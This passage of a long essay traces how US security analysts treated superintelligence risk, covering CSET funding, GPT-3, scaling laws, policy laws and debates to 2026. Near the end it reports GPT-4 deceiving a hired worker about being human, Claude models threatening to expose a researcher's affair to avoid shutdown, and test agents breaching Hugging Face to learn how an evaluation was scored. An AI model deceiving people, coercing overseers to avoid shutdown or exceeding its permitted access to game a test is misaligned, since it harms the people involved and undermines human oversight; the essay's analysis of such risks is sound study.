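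The foundation also had doubts about the grant. It called the risks of advanced AI "speculative and poorly understood" and said it might therefore be too early for anyone to give policymakers useful advice. It worried that a think tank on AI and security could prompt premature regulation and do harm. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left as director.

Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the largest of the later grants, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a smaller one for work on cybersecurity.

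| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the center |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $2 million over two years | AI and cybersecurity, including accident risk in cyber operations |
| September 2020 | Open Philanthropy | CSIS | About $75,000 | Exploring projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
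| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| July 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CNAS | About $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |

Open Philanthropy gave CSET three grants totaling about $102 million, roughly fifteen times what CNAS received from defense contractors between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute. When CSET announced the last grant, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Lack of money could no longer explain why CSET, at least, did not study superintelligence.

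### Jason Matheny's career

In his 2007 *Risk Analysis* paper on human extinction, Matheny argued that although events that could wipe out humanity might be very unlikely, "the expected value of preventing them could be high" because it included the lives of all future people. He used asteroid defense as his worked example.

Jason Matheny's early interest in human extinction did not keep him out of senior security posts. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, then founded CSET and served on the NSCAI. In March 2021 he moved to the White House to work on technology and national security. He became president of RAND in July 2022.

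At CSET's launch, Matheny described AI in ordinary security terms. "AI is an important topic that will have broad effects on security," he said in the press release that Dataversity quoted. This would be true whether or not AI threatened extinction, and a launch announcement is an odd place to discuss that risk, so the remark doesn't show that he had changed his mind or was hiding his real view.

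Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider if he left. Five months after he left for the White House, it gave CSET the $38.9 million. By then the foundation could judge the center by its record.

### How GPT-3 learned from examples

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Before GPT-3, researchers usually trained such a model again on thousands of examples of a single task. A copy trained to answer questions might be useless for translation.

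In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped the second round of training. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network responds. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The researchers set it a task by writing a few examples into the text they gave it. For a translation, a user could write three English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a fourth English sentence. GPT-3 would continue the pattern by producing the French. If the user then typed in some solved sums and an unsolved one, the same network would attempt the arithmetic. This is called few-shot learning, and it does not change any of the parameters.

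In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 got all two-digit additions right, about 80 percent of three-digit ones and about 10 percent of five-digit ones. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit additions right. The researchers also named datasets on which GPT-3 still performed poorly.

GPT-3 was a single trained network that did many different tasks, whereas each of AlphaZero's trained networks could play only one game. GPT-3's range came close to two of the milestones on the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 list: a single method that replaces several, and transfer learning.

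GPT-3 could translate, do sums and write news stories, so "competent in only one task or domain" now described it poorly. There was still a case for calling it narrow, and analysts could reasonably deny that it was general AI, because it handled only text, had learned only to predict words, and could not do most of what an office worker does, let alone meet JASON's definition of AGI. But they could no longer cite the narrowness of every existing system as evidence that general AI was far away.

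### What the scaling laws predicted

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, another OpenAI team had given a reason to expect larger models to be better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power used in training. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase.

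For model size, when data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the law is

L ∝ N^(−0.076),

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling lowers it by about 5 percent. Ten doublings, which make the model about a thousand times larger, lower it by about 40 percent.

The laws also implied how to use more computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the team's rule that model size should grow with computing power at an exponent of 0.73, and data at an exponent of 0.27. Under this rule, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times larger and use not quite twice as much data. DeepMind showed in 2022 that the rule gave too little weight to data, but the basic finding still held that larger training runs predictably lowered the loss.

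In January 2021, the NSCAI's commissioners still described further progress toward AGI as dependent on breakthroughs that were decades away. But the scaling laws suggested that some progress would need only money. A company could use them to estimate a model's loss, or prediction error, before building it, which gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models.

However, the laws predict a model's loss rather than its abilities. Nobody could calculate the loss at which a model would learn to plan a cyberattack, or say whether predicting text would ever lead to general AI. The curve might also flatten beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had measured. An analyst who read the paper in 2020 had good reason to expect better language models, but much less reason to put a date on AGI.

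### CNA's warning about diminishing returns

In October 2020, CNA published Andy Ilachinski's update of its 2017 review of military AI. He wrote that existing AI was narrow, and that AGI was "at best, decades off" and might never arrive. He regretted that people often mistook narrow AI for something like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He listed a "limited capacity" to transfer learning to other problems among the weaknesses of existing systems. GPT-3 had just made that weakness look less fundamental.

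Ilachinski was mainly trying to protect officers from hype, and his caution was good advice for those deciding what to buy in 2020. At a meeting with senior military leaders, he had heard two academics with no experience of military operations suggest that a program like Pluribus, which beat five professional poker players in 2019, could easily be adapted to war. He also recalled a 1958 *New York Times* report that the Navy had the embryo of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious.

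He was less convincing about the direction of research. He recommended that the Pentagon prepare for the possibility that deep learning had entered "an era of diminishing returns", in which more computing power brought only marginal gains. The scaling laws are consistent with this in one sense, because a 5 percent improvement for every doubling is a diminishing return. But abilities matter far more than loss for judging danger, and a modest fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Only the larger of the two GPT-3 versions could reliably add two-digit numbers.

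### CSET's tests of GPT-3

CSET experimented on GPT-3 itself, which few other security think tanks had done. OpenAI gave CSET's researchers free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. The researchers included Andrew Lohn, who had co-written RAND's 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war. They tested whether GPT-3 could write propaganda for a campaign like the one Russia ran during the 2016 American election.

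They divided the work of such a campaign into six tasks. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* summarizes the results:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a longer story with a given worldview | Did well, and consistently so after extra training |
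| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article from a new perspective | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent material for conspiracy theories such as QAnon | Easily copied the style, with unknown effects on believers |
| Wedging | Write messages aimed at members of particular groups | Credible within minutes when a person helped; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Change readers' opinions | Changed some survey answers when people chose the messages |

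For the persuasion task, survey respondents read messages about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China. After they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to the sanctions doubled. The result doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether GPT-3 was more persuasive than a human writer would have been.

The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could help propagandists write far more but would not replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgment that no existing system "could replace the entirety" of the Russian organization behind the 2016 campaign. They considered their results a low-end estimate, since a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. They advised platforms to target the fake accounts that spread such messages, because readers could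 not easily tell when a machine had written them.

CSET's study of GPT-3 and propaganda was careful, and any official could understand the danger it described. The researchers treated GPT-3 as a tool, with a person choosing the aim and editing the results, which was accurate in 2021. They described it to Breaking Defense as "autocomplete on steroids", which is a fair account of the mechanism but makes the model sound more limited than their own table does. The table shows that one program had imitated conspiracy theorists, rewritten the news and tailored arguments to particular audiences, and only one of its six entries mentions extra training. Although the study was about propaganda, it contained some of the best evidence in any security publication that the distinction between narrow and general AI was breaking down.

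### CSET's briefs on accidents

CSET also explained AI safety research to policymakers more thoroughly than any security think tank had before. In its introductory brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), Tim Rudner and Helen Toner wrote that modern machine learning methods "do not come with safety guarantees", unlike the methods engineers use to build aircraft. They sorted the problems into three groups: robustness (whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (whether people can analyze and understand it), and specification (whether its behavior matches what its designers intended). They illustrated specification problems with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

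*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrated the three groups with invented scenarios. In one, an unusual glare over the Bering Strait causes an American missile-defense system to fire interceptors by mistake, and China takes them for an attack and retaliates. In another, managers at a computer-chip factory tell a program called Optimizr to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program overheats the six lithography machines, worth more than $100 million each, that make the chips. The packaging line then has nothing to package, so it never starts and cannot have an outage.

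Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, Optimizr does enormous damage by pursuing the goal people gave it. But the disaster ends when the company goes bankrupt. Arnold and Toner did not consider whether a more capable Optimizr would try to stop its managers from changing the goal.

They came close in another passage, writing that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or as a strategy it had learned in training. Bostrom feared learned resistance, but their scenario illustrates resistance by design, with an autopilot whose designers made it soften sudden commands from the pilots. They based it on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A policymaker who read it would have worried about bad engineering, which is a real problem but much easier to solve.

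The brief does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Arnold and Toner limited themselves to AI that existed or probably soon would, so this was a choice of scope and not an omission in the sense used here. Toner had come to CSET from Open Philanthropy and probably knew the argument about extinction risk. She and Arnold expected AI to spread through society as electricity had, and warned that machine-learning models from 2020 could still be in use decades later. In their scenarios, the danger grows because fragile systems are used in more places. GPT-3 appears only in a note, as an example of computers that write fiction.

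Bostrom argued that the danger grows because AI systems get better. A government that instead blames accidents on weak AI will expect progress to solve much of the problem. Arnold and Toner wrote only that future versions "may be less accident-prone", with no guarantee.

Their recommendations would have helped with either danger. They wanted a shared record of accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, a national facility for testing AI, and cooperation with other countries, possibly including China, "which faces the same accident risks as other AI powers".

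### Kissinger's route to the subject

Henry Kissinger became interested in AI after a conference speaker described a program that would soon master the game of Go. In "How the Enlightenment Ends", his 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, he worried that the program taught itself to win by means that people might not understand. He wondered whether human history might "go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

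Kissinger was one of the few people in the foreign-policy establishment who had compared AI to the conquest of a civilization, but he wrote much more about the incomprehension in that comparison than about the conquest. He worried mainly that AI would produce unintended results, change how people think, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. On the first worry, he thought AI was less likely to turn on its creators, as in science fiction, than to "misinterpret human instructions due to its inherent lack of context".

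Kissinger used the science-fiction label better than most, because he dismissed the film version of the control problem but kept the problem itself. His explanation still differs from Bostrom's. Kissinger's problem was that AI could misunderstand its instructions, which might happen less as AI improves, since a more capable machine should make fewer such mistakes. Bostrom's machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still continue calculating pi, because that is the goal they gave it.

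In November 2021, a month after the NSCAI closed, Kissinger published *The Age of AI* with the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The book was mainly about what happens to human knowledge and judgment when people rely on machines whose reasoning they cannot follow. It opened with AlphaZero, GPT-3 and an antibiotic that researchers had found with machine learning. The three men saw sooner than most security writers that these were all cases of machines finding things people had missed. They discussed AGI briefly and urged rival powers to talk about limits on military AI, as those powers had done with nuclear weapons.

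Kissinger had helped shape American thinking about nuclear war, and his interest in AI made it respectable for officials to call the technology a turning point in history. He did much less to explain to them why it might cause human extinction.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress then put the word "extinction" into law. In June 2022, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022), which became law in December as part of the annual defense act. OpenAI released ChatGPT only three weeks before the act became law, too late to have inspired the bill.

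The act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It tells the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. They had a year to send Congress their first report, and must send another every ten years. Each report has to include:

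- expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years;
- separate estimates, where feasible, for the most worrying threats;
- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years.

These requirements removed two of the usual reasons for setting superintelligence aside. Many experts expected AGI well before the end of the 30-year horizon, and officials could not leave a threat off the list for being improbable.

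But the act does not name AI. The threats it lists are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. AI fits the last of these, but so does synthetic biology, and an agency could have met the requirement while writing very little about AI.

Congress also weakened the part of the bill that might have mattered most for AI. The senators' original text asked for a review of whether intelligence collection and early-warning systems could detect such threats, and gave the director of national intelligence a seat on the committee that would do the work. The final law dropped the committee and the review, and left the director off the list of officials to consult. Progress in a secretive laboratory is much harder to follow than an asteroid, which can be tracked without spies. The White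 House had recommended watching for signs of general AI six years earlier, but Congress asked for an estimate of the danger without requiring anyone to monitor it.

According to RAND (2024), the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA named AI as one of six risks when they asked RAND's homeland security center for the assessment, so a government sponsor had finally ordered a study of whether AI might cause human extinction.

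## 2023 to 2026: Which analysts changed their view and which did not

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing superintelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy 2023), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, reported that the subject had reached congressional hearings and the UN Security Council by September. Joe Biden had described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning".

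Several security analysts came to expect AGI much sooner than they had before. Fewer wrote that people might lose control of it. Others still gave the old reasons for waiting and supported them with better evidence than anyone had offered before 2023.

### When AGI would arrive

The NSCAI's own staff made the sharpest change. In January 2021 the commission had put breakthroughs in general AI "decades away". Some of its staff then moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the private successor that Eric Schmidt set up. There Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, described three trends that could produce AGI:

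- Language models keep improving as companies make them larger.
- Researchers combine those models with newer techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, longer memory, and agents that use software tools.
- Chips, networks, data centers and energy supplies improve.

They expected large advances within 12 to 18 months. They also repeated predictions from the heads of two AI companies. OpenAI's thought AGI might come as soon as 2025, and Anthropic's thought it might come in 2026 or 2027.

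Maykish and colleagues wrote that many of their team had been tracking AGI "since our early days" with the NSCAI. Some of the staff were therefore following AGI closely, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain why the commissioners gave it only a paragraph. But the staff may not have been worried. The 2024 list includes open-ended learning, in which a system keeps improving itself without human direction. Maykish and colleagues called this technique "exciting", although it is close to the first step of Bostrom's argument.

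By January 2025 the expected date for AGI had moved again. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" that year. Some of the move from decades to months came from a looser definition of AGI. SCSP used a scale on which Google DeepMind researchers had already classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, with several levels above it, and conceded that the "virtuoso" level had not arrived. Anyone who used JASON's stricter definition could have accepted SCSP's forecast and still expected AGI to be decades away.

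SCSP also gave little evidence for its forecast. Its footnote cites a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a magazine article by SCSP's own chief executive. At the NSCAI, the same circle of people had made a very different forecast, "decades away", and given no source for it.

The Brookings Institution made a better case for continued waiting in July 2025. It argued that exponential growth has to end in a finite system, and that in 2024 the industry had apparently found that more data and computing power brought diminishing returns. Companies had turned to giving models more time to work on each question, but this had helped mainly in science, math, logic and coding, where answers are clear. OpenAI had run into trouble with its planned GPT-5 and released it as GPT-4.5, which still made up answers about 37 percent of the time. In a survey by a professional association of AI researchers,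 76 percent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

This is far more evidence than the Congressional Research Service gave for "many decades". But the survey result is about the method and is little help in predicting the date. A researcher who thought that AGI needed one more good idea, and that somebody would have it by 2028, would have been counted in the 76 percent. Progress in coding also matters more than Brookings allowed, because AI research is largely writing and running code. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing such research even as well as an ordinary technician. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, is much more skeptical about AGI than Brookings was. Yet four months after Brookings wrote this, he noted in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025)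 that Anthropic's developers were already using its Claude models to help write software for new versions of Claude.

Brookings conceded more about the danger itself than most of the deferrals written before 2023. It argued that the comforting view of AI systems as tools that do only what people tell them to do is incomplete. Its examples include GPT-4, which pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a hired worker would solve a test meant to keep machines out. In another example, Anthropic's Claude models threatened during a trial to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down before they finished their tasks. Brookings concluded that until researchers made progress on such problems, building generally intelligent systems "seems to be extremely risky". It therefore accepted most of Bostrom's argument but disputed the timing, and its advice that there was "plenty of time"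 depends entirely on the forecast.

### Loss of control

Eric Schmidt changed his view of AGI's dangers as well as its timing. The NSCAI, which he chaired, had described AGI as distant and desirable without discussing its dangers. His next book with Henry Kissinger, published after Kissinger's death, was much darker. Lindsay quotes a passage about a competition to build a single dominant intelligence, in which humanity would probably "either lose control of an existential race among multiple actors" or live under an unchecked victor. "Control" here means control of the race. The book also says that unmanaged AI is as great a risk to its creators as to its users.

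In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their central argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that one state is close to building a superintelligence.
2. If it keeps control of the machine, it can dominate every other state.
3. If it loses control, the machine threatens everybody.
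4. Its rivals' survival is at stake in both cases, so they have good reason to sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centers.
5. A state that expects sabotage should not make a bid for sole control of AI.

They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the leading powers' position. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

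Step 3 is the danger that the NSCAI left out. Schmidt and his co-authors presented it as a reason for one government to attack another, an argument strategists can use without knowing anything about alignment research.

The scheme has serious weaknesses. A rival has to know how close a project is to succeeding, and if it guesses wrong it may start a war over a machine that would never have worked. RAND made the same point about missile launchers in 2018. Richard Danzig's earlier objection that deterrence does not prevent accidents also applies. The threat of sabotage might persuade Washington or Beijing not to seek dominance, but it would do little to stop a company from building something dangerous that it believes is safe.

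RAND also returned to a question it had put aside. Its 2018 paper assumed that superintelligence already existed and gave it "only limited relevance" to nuclear war. In 2025 its researchers studied the period before and just after AGI arrives. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on six runs of a crisis exercise in which participants advised the president. In the scenario, participants first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

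The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Their advice depended on which danger they put first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who emphasized safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted the government to respond so fast that it would bypass its normal procedures.

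The exercise is evidence of how people reason under pressure, not of what AGI would do. But the participants discussed the safety of humanity and competition with China in the same meeting, and some were willing to trade one off against the other.

RAND also examined extinction directly. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule this out or show conclusively that it was possible. They reached this answer by working through the cases, which JASON had not done before dismissing such claims.

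CNAS's published tone changed too. In 2019 its analyst Paul Scharre had dismissed fears of a robot uprising. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that a system more capable than every human "could also escape human control entirely". It argued that policymakers should take precautions because nobody knew whether AGI was possible, or whether people could "control it or survive its advent". Before 2023, official documents had usually drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. One article does not prove that Scharre or anyone else at CNAS had changed their mind.

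### Congress gives the Pentagon a task

In December 2025 Congress assigned the kind of work that the studies of 2017 and 2018 had failed to propose. Section 1535 of the annual defense act, Public Law 119-60, required the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, posts that Robert Work and Paul Selva, respectively, held in 2016.

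The committee has to meet at least every three months. Its duties include:

- writing a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyzing, over several time horizons, which models and technologies could lead to AGI;
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it;
- setting limits that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and assessing whether people can override the AI that commanders use.

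The second duty is roughly the monitoring that the National Science and Technology Council recommended nine years earlier. It is now required by law, and the deputy secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part of the report.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that Congress did not define AGI. The omission could matter because the committee should be writing rules for systems already on sale if it uses the scale SCSP used, but could decide that nothing relevant would exist for many years if it uses JASON's definition.

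Section 1535 does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its clause on threats covers only adversaries' use of AI. It treats loss of control as a problem for military commanders, who might be unable to overrule a system they depend on. Committee members could use the clause on overriding AI to study an AGI that resisted its American owners, but the law does not require this.

The same act has more immediate measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, one section creates a team to set standards for testing AI models, and another creates a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the Pentagon can experiment with AI.

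### The race takes in AGI

Congress had already received a much bolder proposal in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

SCSP took up the idea two months later and asked for several "Manhattan-styled programs" at once. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge. A steering committee, modeled on the 1940 body whose scientists drove the creation of radar and the atomic bomb, would have six months to organize the effort. SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned against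 the United States.

The six-page memo mentions "controllable" AGI once, in a sentence about an institute in Beijing that works on it. SCSP cited the institute as evidence of China's ambition and did not suggest that the United States do the same work.

In January 2025, SCSP, the organization Schmidt had founded, called for Manhattan-style programs. But in March, he and his co-authors argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, saying China was unlikely to do nothing while the United States built a machine that could dominate China or destroy everyone.

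| Proposal | How it treats AGI | Dangers besides losing the race |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | A capability to acquire before China does | None in the recommendation |
| SCSP, January 2025 | The basis of American dominance "for the next century" | Theft, sabotage and hostile use |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | A bid for power that rivals would sabotage | Loss of control, war and terrorism |
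| Section 1535, December 2025 | A future military system, and a possible enemy weapon | Commanders who cannot override their own AI |

These documents are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the arms-race frame had kept superintelligence out of security writing. Analysts still used that frame in 2024, and they easily fitted AGI into it once they believed AGI was near. The assumption that AI would stay narrow had therefore probably done more to keep superintelligence out.

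Seeing AI as a contest between states may still explain why some analysts took up AGI but not the risk of losing control of it. The US-China Commission and SCSP discussed who would have AGI first but not whether the winner could control it, as the CNAS reports of 2018 had done for narrow AI. But they could have held this view and still discussed control. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang also wrote about a contest between states, and loss of control was essential to their argument.

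### The distraction argument with evidence

Matt O'Shaughnessy's 2023 commentary for Carnegie is the most complete restatement of the older case against discussing superintelligence. He first disputed the forecast of superintelligence, writing that the history of machine learning was full of short-lived trends and that good training data and computing power were getting more expensive. He added that language models still produced false facts and performed poorly on unfamiliar events, and that many computer scientists thought reliable systems would need breakthroughs that might never come. He preferred to think of AI as the latest stage of a decades-long process in which math and data had gained influence over modern life. In his view, most of its problems were therefore familiar, such as bias in predictive policing.

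O'Shaughnessy then asked whether concern about superintelligence was diverting resources, justifying costly policies, or keeping people out of the debate. Before 2023, the distraction argument had mostly rested on the general point that attention is limited, but he had documents to cite. The White House had just negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the leading AI companies. These applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so the companies could sign without changing anything they were selling. In testimony to Congress, Sam Altman proposed licenses for future systems and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

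This is a specific and believable way for talk of future dangers to weaken present rules, even if everyone who raises those dangers is sincere. But the objection is mainly to how the commitments were drafted. Officials could have written them to cover both current and future models, and a government that had ignored superintelligence might well have got no commitments at all.

His point about who takes part is harder to answer. If AI becomes a matter of national security, decisions move to places such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups, poorer countries and people whose jobs are at risk have little access and security analysts have a good deal. Most of the analysts covered here would have gained influence if governments had accepted the superintelligence argument, so their earlier lack of interest in it is harder to explain as self-serving.

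O'Shaughnessy warned that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push Washington to impose riskier restrictions on China, or to require licenses, which small companies could not afford, for training advanced models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". By October, a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the government's use of export controls and requests to companies as licensing in practice. This makes it hard to maintain the White House's 2016 position that the most advanced systems should have little influence on current policy.

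O'Shaughnessy conceded at the end that evidence might someday emerge "that superintelligence is more than just science fiction". He did not describe what that evidence would be, whereas the National Science and Technology Council had listed milestones.

### An open rejection in 2025

Lindsay went further than Carnegie or Brookings. In a November 2025 essay for Perry World House, a global policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he put the chances of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

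The first of his three main arguments is about motives. AI companies benefit when people believe their products will soon outthink humanity, and regulation based on that fear would burden their smaller competitors. Defense contractors and procurement offices benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory. Lindsay had seen similar exaggeration in cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic attacks overshadowed ordinary espionage. These incentives are real and give readers of SCSP's memo a reason to check claims about AGI, but they don't show that the claims are false.

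Second, Lindsay found contradictions in what people predicted about AGI, especially in Kissinger and Schmidt's book, where AI brings both order and chaos, and both certainty and ignorance. Because anything follows from a contradiction, he thought such stories could justify any policy. He is right that the book is loosely argued. But one of the passages he quotes says that humanity will either lose control of a race or fall under a victor's power. That is ordinary uncertainty between two outcomes, not a contradiction, and Pentagon planners make such predictions about China all the time.

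The third part is the strongest. Military decisions require judgment about goals, values and the purpose of a war, and Lindsay argued that machines cannot supply it. He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to decide what matters. Automated forces would therefore depend on human judgment even more than older ones did. If Lindsay is right, officers who expect AI to think for them will find themselves in long wars that it cannot win.

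That is a good warning about military automation, and it may remain true for a long time. But it does not answer Bostrom's argument that a machine built to calculate pi would be dangerous because it doesn't care either.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents were far short of superintelligence and didn't need values of their own to carry out the attack, so the incident fits Bostrom's account of misdirected goals better than the view that machines without commitments stay harmless.

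### The government adopts the word

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). He then polled his followers on Truth Social, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, and the order had nothing to do with Bostrom's argument. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

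The Pentagon has renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). The office's programs continue unchanged, including Maven, the military's AI targeting and intelligence system. The head of the office has a seat on the committee that Congress created to plan for AGI. A search for "superintelligence" in federal documents would have found very little before 2023, but in documents from late 2026 it will find many results, most of them about ordinary software.

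## Was the dismissal reasonable on the evidence available before 2023?

The analysts could have been right that general AI was decades away and still wrong to give the risk almost no attention. "Science fiction" may also have been an unfair description, since a distant danger can still be real. Each judgment should be assessed separately, based on what people could have known before 2023.

Judging whether the dismissal was reasonable is difficult because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked people how likely each possible result had been. Some were also told how the war had supposedly ended, and they rated that ending as more likely than the others did, whichever ending they were given.

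Security analysts know from Pearl Harbor that warnings can be hard to recognize until after the event. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, showed in 1962 that there had been plenty of warnings of the attack, but that they were mixed with a lot of irrelevant material. GPT-3 looks like an obvious warning to anyone who has since watched AI solve famous problems in mathematics, but it was less obvious in 2020, when GPT-3 usually got five-digit sums wrong.

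### What AI researchers said when asked

From 2014, analysts could look up what experts thought about general AI. Müller and Bostrom ran a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, released a short version of the results in 2014, and published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. Those invited were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

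Müller and Bostrom asked respondents when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents also estimated how such machines would affect humanity in the long run, and on average gave an 18 percent chance to the worst option, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

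The sample was a weak point. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, while 72 had attended the AGI conferences. People who attend AGI conferences probably think AGI is closer than their colleagues do. But Müller and Bostrom reported each group separately, so readers could look at the most-cited group alone. That group gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance, and an average of 8 percent for existential catastrophe, which was less than half the full sample's estimate but still substantial.

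Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a better sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In spring 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. They also defined human-level AI more strictly, as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

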